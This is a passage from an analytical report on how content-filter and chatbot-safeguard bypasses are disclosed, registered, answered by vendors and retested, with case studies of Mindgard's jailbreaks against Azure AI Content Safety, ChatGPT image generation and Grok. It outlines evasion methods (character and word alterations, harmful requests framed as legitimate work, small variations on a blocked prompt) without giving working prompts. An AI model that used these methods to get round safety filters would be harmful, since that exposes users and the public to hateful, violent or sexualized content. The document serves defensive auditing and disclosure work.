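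The auditors did not notify vendors because the successful prompts presented harmful requests as legitimate work, a kind of framing that earlier papers had already described. An embargo could not have kept it secret. However, a vendor may know about this kind of framing without knowing that its current model fails on a particular example. Three private messages would have taken little effort and given the vendors cases to test.

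Withholding the prompts' exact wording from the report is also hard to reconcile with not sharing it privately with the vendor. If the wording would help attackers enough to justify withholding it, it would probably help the vendor too. Owiredu-Ashley could reply that wording can save an attacker time without revealing a new flaw. That is a good reason not to call the finding a new vulnerability, but a weaker reason not to share the prompts with the vendor.

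The security firm Skylight made similar choices in 2019, when it published a way to get malicious files past an antivirus product from BlackBerry Cylance. SecurityWeek reported that Skylight withheld some details to prevent abuse but did not give BlackBerry Cylance a chance to release a patch first. The company then disputed Skylight's description of the flaw as a universal bypass. If Skylight had contacted the company privately, they might have settled that question before customers read about it. The case for advance notice was stronger than in *ADVERSA*, because Skylight was publishing a specific weakness in one company's product.

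*ADVERSA* also gives enough detail about its results for readers to find two errors without seeing the attack prompts. It says that the attacking model lost three of ten possible turns against Gemini because of its own refusals. But it also reports an average of 8.2 rounds over five conversations, or 41 rounds in total, so the attacker lost about 7 percent of its turns, not 30. The paper also says that the ranking of harm categories was the same for all three models, but its results show that GPT-5.2 failed on social engineering and not on misinformation, supposedly the weakest category.

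### How much detail to publish

Publishing the test items lets other people repeat the audit, check the labels and run the same test on another filter. If a vendor claims a fix, they can also check whether the original cases still get through. But someone could copy the items to get past a filter that is still in use, and a vendor could train its filter on them.

The risk of misuse from publishing test items depends on the type of harm involved. Most readers would learn very little from a list of misspelled insults, but someone could do serious damage with a wording that gets a request about weapons past the filter. An auditor can reasonably publish the insults and withhold the weapons requests, as long as the report gives the number of items withheld and their results.

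Auditors have no choice about whether to disclose some material. Even submitting images of child sexual abuse as evidence may be illegal, and Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed included any guidance on this. Their own reporting tool begins with a question about such material and directs people to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

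Several courses lie between publishing everything and publishing nothing:

| Course | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Summary results by class | Whether the rates agree with each other | They have to trust the items and labels |
| A verdict for every item, without its text | Every calculation and comparison | They still cannot judge whether the items were valid |
| Vetted access to the full set | Everything, if approved | Someone has to decide whom to approve |
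| Held-back items for later tests | Whether a fix works on unfamiliar cases | Each item is new to the vendor only once |

A verdict for each item is probably the best minimum for an audit report to disclose, since it reveals little to an attacker. The auditor can number the items and give each one's harm category, the type of alteration, and the filter's verdict before and after the alteration.

Vetted access works better if somebody other than the author decides who gets it, because an author may be hard to reach or may not want a critic to have the data. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would verify people who submit jailbreaks, grade the findings, notify the affected companies and publish totals, including how long fixes took. In the meantime, they want non-disclosure agreements to cover only full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could then warn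 governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or an embargo. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in how such a system works.

The clearinghouse would also host shared datasets for training classifiers. These could help vendors repair their filters quickly, but the same items could then no longer show whether a repair works on new cases. The auditor can avoid this problem by dividing the items at random before the first test. Suppose the auditor has 800 altered harmful items, sends 400 to the filter, finds that 40 percent get through, and gives all 400 to the vendor. After an update, the filter lets through only 5 percent of those items but 36 percent of the unused ones. Since the two halves were similar, the update has mostly taught the filter to catch the disclosed items rather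 than altered harmful items in general.

The second half of the test items has to be unused because a hosted filter receives every item the auditor sends, so a vendor that keeps logs could find those items and train on them even if the auditor never publishes them. To show that nobody changed the held-back items in the meantime, the auditor can publish a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. The hash is not evidence of the items' quality, so an independent reviewer should still check them.

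### How registries record filter failures

A registry gives each flaw a lasting entry that other people can refer to. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) has one for a commercial content filter, AVID-2026-R0435. The entry, *Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety Guardrail Evasion* (2026), lists Microsoft as the developer and credits two people at the testing company Mindgard. According to the description, they could fully evade the filter or greatly reduce its accuracy on a dataset of hate speech. The report date is listed as March 4, 2024.

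The entry shows who reported what, and roughly when. It doesn't name the dataset or give the filter's settings, the types of alteration, the number of attempts or any error rate. The fields for deployer and impact are empty. "Fully evade" and "greatly reduce" could describe very different results, and a deployer cannot tell which applies to its own settings. The entry lists "Version: 0.3.3" without specifying whether that is the version of the filter or of something else, such as the record format. It also omits what Microsoft did about the flaw, so a reader in 2026 cannot tell whether the flaw still exists.

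The best-known registry, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), is harder to use for filter failures. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* explain that a CVE ID lets people be sure they are discussing the same vulnerability. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model misled by altered input is usually still working as trained. It places the fault in the surrounding application, which failed to detect the malicious input, and says a CVE ID should identify a specific, fixable weakness there. CVE Board minutes (2025) record a similar view from the program's AI working group, that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

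This reasoning is less convincing for content filters, because detecting harmful input is their whole purpose. If the application is at fault for failing to detect altered input, a filter sold to detect it might well be the faulty part. NVIDIA also makes filters, so it has an interest in how fault is assigned. Its other objection is harder to answer. NVIDIA says CVE covers weaknesses that compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a filter that misses a hateful comment may compromise none of them.

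Disclosure practice is not entirely consistent. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) treated the failure of a machine-learning malware classifier as a vulnerability and gave a cutoff date for the affected versions. The case is only a partial precedent for filters that screen for hate speech or self-harm content, because malware is itself a security threat.

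A closer case is CVE-2026-4399, a flaw that let users bypass the restrictions on a chatbot called Millie through their messages. *Multiple vulnerabilities in 1millionbot Millie chatbot*, a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 8.7 out of 10. The notice classifies it as CWE-1427, which, according to CIRCL's database, covers prompts that leave a model unable to distinguish a user's text from the developer's instructions. The flaw is in how the chatbot builds its prompts, and a filter without this flaw can still miss a harmful comment.

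Even these records contradict each other. INCIBE says version 3.6.0 contains the fix, while the CVE Program's 2026 record of the same title lists 3.6.0 as affected. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-4399* entry classifies the flaw differently, as command injection. A deployer running 3.6.0 would have to ask the vendor which record is right.

Hosted filters also lack some of the information a good CVE record needs. In 2026, the CVE Program drew up the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* for AI companies that find vulnerabilities in other people's software. It asks them for reproducible evidence, a link to a repository or download, and preferably a range of affected versions. An auditor could supply all of these for Llama Guard, but not for a hosted filter whose vendor publishes no model version.

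Registries for AI flaws accept a wider range of problems. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behavior that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, which includes a filter that misses hate speech. But the 12 reporting systems they surveyed collect very different information, on forms that range from seven fields to 53. Most collect only a model's name or leave other details to an open text box, although developers said they also need the version, the access channel and the user's location. Only two record whether the finding is already public.

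Longpre and colleagues' own tool, FLARE-AI, has up to 30 fields, six of them required. It produces one report in a standard format, which the finder can download or send to dozens of developers, registries and coordinators. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports can go directly into CERT/CC's system, and CERT/CC can then issue CVE IDs and notices where warranted. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

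A report on a third-party filter would need to identify the filter separately from the model behind it and give the filter's threshold. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that organizations could subscribe to reports by tag, as Meta might for one of its models. If filters had tags too, a deployer could learn about a weakness in the filter it uses without waiting for the vendor to announce it.

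## How vendors respond to published weaknesses

A deployer who finds a weakness listed in a registry needs to know what the vendor did about it. AVID's entry for Azure AI Content Safety leaves this out, and vendors' own statements are often too vague to show whether a filter has improved.

### Six kinds of response

A vendor can fix all or part of the problem, advise deployers to change their settings, dispute the finding, rule it out of scope or say nothing. Many responses combine several of these.

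| Response | Evidence that would establish it | What people may mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | A retest in which new cases of the same type no longer get through and false alarms have not risen | A block on the reported examples |
| Partial fix | A retest with a lower but still substantial bypass rate | A statement that the vendor has "strengthened" the filter |
| New guidance to deployers | A dated change to the documentation that names the setting to change | General advice that was already there |
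| Dispute of method or severity | A specific objection that someone can check, such as a wrong setting or mislabeled items | A remark that the problem is rare |
| Ruling out of scope | A written rule and the vendor's decision under it | A report sent to the wrong department |
| Silence | Proof that the message arrived, and the date by which no answer had come | A repair that the vendor made without announcing it |

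BlackBerry Cylance objected to the word "universal," and someone could check that objection by testing whether the bypass worked on every malicious file. When DeepSeek described a finding as a traditional jailbreak, it disputed what to call the finding without saying whether the jailbreak still worked.

### Microsoft and the Azure filter

Mindgard, a London company that sells automated security testing for AI, tested two parts of Azure AI Content Safety in early 2024. Text moderation rates harmful text by severity, and Prompt Shield detects attempts to trick the model. Mindgard's *Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* gives these dates:

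- February 20, 2024: Mindgard discovered the weakness.
- March 4: Mindgard reported the text moderation weakness to Microsoft, which acknowledged the report three days later.
- June 6: Mindgard reported the Prompt Shield weakness.
- June 18: The disclosure closed. Microsoft rated the issue "moderate" and said that fixes would come in later updates.
- October: Microsoft had deployed stronger protections.

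Mindgard also dates public disclosure to June 18, but the press release in SecurityInfoWatch's *Security vulnerabilities detected in Microsoft's Azure AI system filters* (2024) appeared on October 29, nearly eight months after the first report. If the details were public in June, Microsoft was still working on its fixes then.

The test has weaknesses that Microsoft could have raised. Mindgard reports that text moderation had a "detection accuracy" of 90 percent on 1,000 comments from a white supremacist forum. Only 109 of those comments were labeled as hate speech, so a filter that flagged nothing would have been right 89.1 percent of the time. If the 90 percent is overall accuracy, it is almost no evidence of how much hate speech the filter caught. The press release presents it as the detection rate for harmful content, which would be a much better result.

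Surface changes reduced detection by text moderation by 83 to 100 percent, and changes to individual words reduced it by up to 58 percent. For Prompt Shield, four kinds of surface change reduced detection by 78.24 to 100 percent, while a fifth raised it by 12.32 percent. These percentages appear to be relative to the starting rate of 89.03 percent, because raising that rate by 12.32 percent gives almost exactly 100. By the same calculation, the fall of 78.24 percent leaves a detection rate of 19.37 percent. The press release lists this figure as a result for text moderation, probably by mistake.

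Prompt Shield may have been reacting to the fifth kind of surface change itself, in which case it would also flag harmless text with the same change. Mindgard reports no test of such text. It also counted a comment as getting past text moderation whenever the severity score fell below 4, so a deployer with a stricter threshold might still have blocked some of those comments.

Microsoft responded to Mindgard's findings by saying it had "taken appropriate action to further strengthen our safety filters", according to CSO's *Security researchers circumvent Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety*. The company described the behavior as "limited to a small number of prompts" and said that it affected only the user's own session and posed no security risk to others. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's chief executive, replied that Microsoft's own Security Response Center had classified the findings as vulnerabilities.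 He argued that even if few prompts were affected, the filter was not working as stated.

The argument about the user's session makes sense for a chatbot whose answers only one person reads, but Azure AI Content Safety is also sold for screening user-generated content, such as comments. The argument fails there because everyone on the page can see a hateful comment that the filter missed. Microsoft also said that people would not encounter the problem when using the service as intended. That is probably true, but it is a poor defense of Prompt Shield, which is meant to stop people who misuse the service.

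Microsoft claimed at least a partial fix and disputed the severity of the weaknesses. Mindgard's press release says that they had become less effective by October, "either through outright fixes or improvements in detection", but gives no new error rates. Mindgard sells testing and has little reason to exaggerate a repair, so its agreement is some evidence of improvement, unless it was only repeating what Microsoft had told it.

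Nobody appears to have published an independent retest of the original cases, and two reports from 2025 do not show how much Microsoft's changes helped. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Mindgard and Lancaster University, reports that altered prompts still often got past Prompt Shield, but it gives no test dates and does not compare the filter before and after the fix. Enkrypt AI (2025), which sells a rival filter, reported that guardrails from Microsoft, Amazon and Meta let through at least some of 2,160 attacks.

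### OpenAI and ChatGPT's image safeguards

In May 2026, Mindgard told OpenAI that people could get ChatGPT to produce gory and sexualized images. The safeguards involved are OpenAI's own, not a third-party filter, but a deployer who buys a filter could face the same sequence of partial repairs. Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026) retells the BBC's report of the story.

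OpenAI first sent an automated reply. Mindgard easily got around an attempt to block the prompt, and OpenAI took further action only after the BBC contacted it. The company then said, "After investigating this trend, we've introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt." It said it also has several layers of image protection and combines automated systems with human review. Mindgard found that further small changes still worked.

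Accounts of OpenAI's first response differ slightly. Malwarebytes, a security company, wrote that OpenAI had apparently not responded to the May report by June 22, the day Mindgard published its own post. Both accounts can be right if Malwarebytes did not count an automated reply as a response.

The BBC's questions may well have prompted the second set of safeguards, but OpenAI could already have been working on them. Dated records of the company's changes would help settle this. They would also be more useful to a deployer than the statement, in which OpenAI did not say what it changed or how well the changes worked.

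If Mindgard's claim about the small changes is right, the second repair was incomplete, but a few successful attempts do not show how often the safeguards still failed. Measuring that would take many more attempts, and Mindgard stopped because of what the images already contained. That was a reasonable ethical choice, but someone else should check the claim because the company has a commercial interest.

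Mindgard had described a similar sequence a few months earlier. According to its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), Mindgard told OpenAI on January 28 that ChatGPT could produce sexualized images of real and fictitious people, and published the finding 22 days later. OpenAI said it had fixed that weakness, but Mindgard told the BBC that another method still worked. In both cases the repair seems to have been too narrow, but both reports come from Mindgard and neither includes a measured rate.

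OpenAI's product documents do not show whether the company fixed the weakness that Mindgard reported. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) says that the product's core protections rest on the same foundations as those of the previous version. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes the same foundations, with safeguards added for new risks from more capable models. That explanation does not connect the added safeguards to Mindgard's report.

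### Silence and a conventional privacy flaw

In July 2026, Mindgard reported a weakness in Grok's image safeguards. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). This is weak evidence that the company did nothing, because it may have replied to Mindgard or changed its safeguards.

Axios also had trouble confirming that the weakness still existed. Mindgard supplied a video in which the jailbreak worked, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the same prompt. Mindgard said repeated attempts can eventually succeed. The two results are compatible because a jailbreak that works only occasionally can fail many times in a row. For example, if each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of working, ten attempts would all fail about 60 percent of the time.

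Researchers told the vendors of five filters about a weakness and had received no reply when they published their paper in October 2026.

Vendors sometimes ignore conventional security flaws too, so such cases don't necessarily show that they take filter flaws less seriously. Whisper Leak is a privacy flaw, only partly comparable to a filter flaw, that lets someone watching encrypted traffic infer the topic of a chatbot conversation. Researchers began reporting it to 28 AI providers in June 2025. Several fixed it, while others declined to or did not respond.

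The cases are too few and too different to establish which kind of flaw gets a worse response from vendors. Many providers received reports of Whisper Leak over several months, while the Mindgard cases became known partly because journalists covered them. A filter weakness that a vendor quietly fixed might never have made the news. A fair comparison would follow all reports sent to the same vendors, match them by severity and record the outcome after the same number of days.

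Vendors may still plausibly respond less well to filter flaws than to Whisper Leak. Whisper Leak exposes one person's conversation to someone else, which is clearly a privacy problem. When someone gets a harmful answer from a chatbot, the vendor can argue that the user caused the problem and was the only one to see the result. Microsoft's rules treat the two situations very differently.

### Security flaw or content issue

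Microsoft's severity rules for AI systems separate security vulnerabilities from content-related issues and rate vulnerabilities by their consequences. If a vulnerability lets an attacker use altered input to steal another user's data or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, Microsoft rates it "critical" when the victim doesn't have to do anything and "important" when the victim has to click something.

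Microsoft treats content-related issues as either in scope or out of scope for investigation and currently gives them no severity rating. The listed categories include hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and incitement to violence. Microsoft focuses on finished services that are public or built into its products. It also considers how detailed the model's response is, whether the information is already available and how the user interacted with the system. Content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is in scope only if it reveals information not readily available to the public.

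The same filter failure can therefore fall into different categories. Suppose an assistant uses a filter to check incoming emails, and an altered email gets through. If the email makes the assistant send the user's files to a stranger without any action by the user, the problem could be critical. If it only makes the assistant write something offensive, Microsoft would assess the result as a content issue.

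A hateful comment written by a person does not clearly fit either category. Microsoft says its content categories cover "AI-generated content", but a person wrote this comment. The comment also exposes nobody's data. The rules list altered input that causes a model to produce incorrect output, and a filter's wrong verdict might count as one. But Microsoft says that content-related issues are assessed separately, and it reserves the right to classify anything the rules do not cover. An auditor who reports this kind of miss should ask Microsoft which rule it applied.

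Microsoft made a similar distinction when it described a jailbreak that its own researchers had discovered. It said the jailbreak could defeat content filters but did not directly threaten other users' privacy or the security of the AI system. This distinction is reasonable for deciding which team should handle a report, but it is less useful for judging a product whose main purpose is to filter content.

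OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of some safety failures through their jailbreak bounty programs, but these programs cover only narrow and especially dangerous subjects. An auditor who finds that a filter misses hateful comments needs a different reporting channel. The filter may still need repair even if the vendor rules the finding out of scope for a bounty.

### Reasons for a limited response

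In guidance from June, Microsoft (2024) argued that a jailbreak should have no severity of its own, because the harm depends on what happens next. A harmful answer shown to one user is a limited incident, but the problem is more serious if other people can see the content or the system can act automatically.

The guidance also recommends several layers of protection, on the assumption that any generative model may be susceptible to jailbreaks. A vendor can reasonably give a filter weakness a lower priority if the model usually refuses the prompts that get through. However, the vendor would need evidence about the whole product to justify the lower priority, and a company that sells filters separately may not know which model or other protections a customer uses.

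New variations are a further difficulty. Microsoft says people regularly discover them, and that it then tests and mitigates them. For example, it had addressed one multi-message jailbreak in its filters, although AI models remained susceptible to it. A vendor that regularly receives new variations may sensibly wait and fix a whole class at once, but deployers need to know in the meantime that the weakness is still there.

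Repairs can also block harmless content. The prompt in the ChatGPT case resembled a popular one that people shared for harmless jokes. If 10,000 people used the popular prompt and 10 used the harmful version, a safeguard that could not distinguish the two would block 1,000 harmless requests for every harmful one. Checking the finished image might avoid many false alarms, but it would require extra processing for every image and produce errors of its own. OpenAI did not explain in its statement how it made this choice.

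Some vendors leave part of the choice of filter settings to deployers. Microsoft advises them to set the filter's severity threshold to "the most restrictive options, suitable for your application". This is sound general advice, but deployers could misread it and choose the loosest setting, which Microsoft's documentation labels "most restrictive". The guidance came out two days before Mindgard reported the Prompt Shield weakness, so it was not a response to that report. Useful new guidance would specify the affected filter, the exact setting to choose and the likely increase in false alarms.

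Microsoft also promised that future posts about newly discovered jailbreaks would include test results and explain how it had updated its own systems. The statement it gave CSO about the Azure filter contained neither. Vendors can publish both without revealing the altered prompts, by giving the bypass rate for each class before and after the update.

### How to retest a claimed fix

A sound retest uses the original cases to check whether they still get through, new cases of the same class to check whether the fix works beyond the reported examples, and harmless controls to check whether the vendor achieved the fix by blocking too much.

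Suppose a filter originally had a bypass rate of 40 percent and flagged 3 percent of harmless items altered in the same way. The table gives three possible results after an update.

| Result | Bypass rate, original cases | Bypass rate, new cases | Altered harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized patch | 2% | 38% | 3% |
| Block on the format | 2% | 3% | 70% |
| General repair | 6% | 8% | 4% |

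An auditor who retested only the original cases would rank the general repair last, although it is the only one of the three repairs that made the filter much better at recognizing harmful content that has been altered.

One simple measure is how much of the improvement on the original cases carries over to the new ones:

carry-over = (*b*₀ − *b*ₙ) / (*b*₀ − *b*ₒ)

Here *b*₀ is the bypass rate before the update, and *b*ₙ and *b*ₒ are the rates afterward on the new and original cases. The memorized patch has a carry-over of about 5 percent and the general repair about 94 percent. The block on the format scores 97 percent, so the measure is misleading without the harmless controls. The measure also requires the new and original cases to be equally difficult, which they should be if one set was split at random.

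An auditor can create a new test by putting a new request through a disclosed alteration, applying a new alteration of the same class to a disclosed request, or changing both. If the filter catches disclosed requests with new alterations but misses new requests, it has probably learned the wording of the disclosed requests. If it catches new requests only with the disclosed alterations, it has probably learned those particular alterations. Mindgard made small changes to the ChatGPT prompt, which tested the repair close to the original case. Failing such a test is a bad sign, but passing it would not establish that the repair works more widely.

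Harmless controls should include both plain and altered items. If the updated filter flags more altered harmless items but no more plain ones, the vendor has probably trained it to flag the format itself. If it flags more of both, the vendor may only have lowered the threshold. In that case, deployers could perhaps have had the same protection earlier by changing a setting, with the same increase in false alarms.

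The auditor also has to send the unaltered harmful items again, because an update can change how many of them the filter flags. Suppose the old filter flags 90 of 100 unaltered items and lets through 36 of those 90 after alteration, a bypass rate of 40 percent. The updated filter flags only 60 unaltered items and lets through 6 of those after alteration, a bypass rate of 10 percent. If the items each version missed unaltered also get through after alteration, both versions let through 46 of the 100 altered items, so users get no extra protection even though the bypass rate has fallen by three quarters.

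Small retests can confirm only large changes in the bypass rate. If the rate was 40 percent on 200 items and is 32 percent on 200 new ones, the 95 percent interval for the improvement runs from about −1 to 17 percentage points, so the filter may not have improved. With 1,000 items in each group, the interval for the same difference is about 4 to 12 points, which would be fairly clear evidence of a partial fix.

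An auditor can run the old and new versions of a downloadable filter on the same items. The old version of a hosted filter usually becomes unavailable when the vendor updates it, unless the vendor keeps it running for the retest. The auditor should also keep the threshold, other settings and attempt budget the same in both tests.

The Azure case would now be hard to retest properly. The hate-speech comments came from a public dataset, so Microsoft could have trained later versions on them, with or without Mindgard's report. An auditor could still write new comments, alter them in the same ways and measure the current filter's error rates. But without the 2024 version to test on the same comments, the auditor could not tell how much of the filter's performance came from the repair.

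A third party could run the retest, because the original finder may want to show that the weakness persists and the vendor may want to show that it is gone. The third party could get the unused items from the finder and the date of the update from the vendor, then publish the results whichever side they favor. It should repeat the test after later updates, because a vendor can accidentally undo a repair when it retrains the filter for something else.
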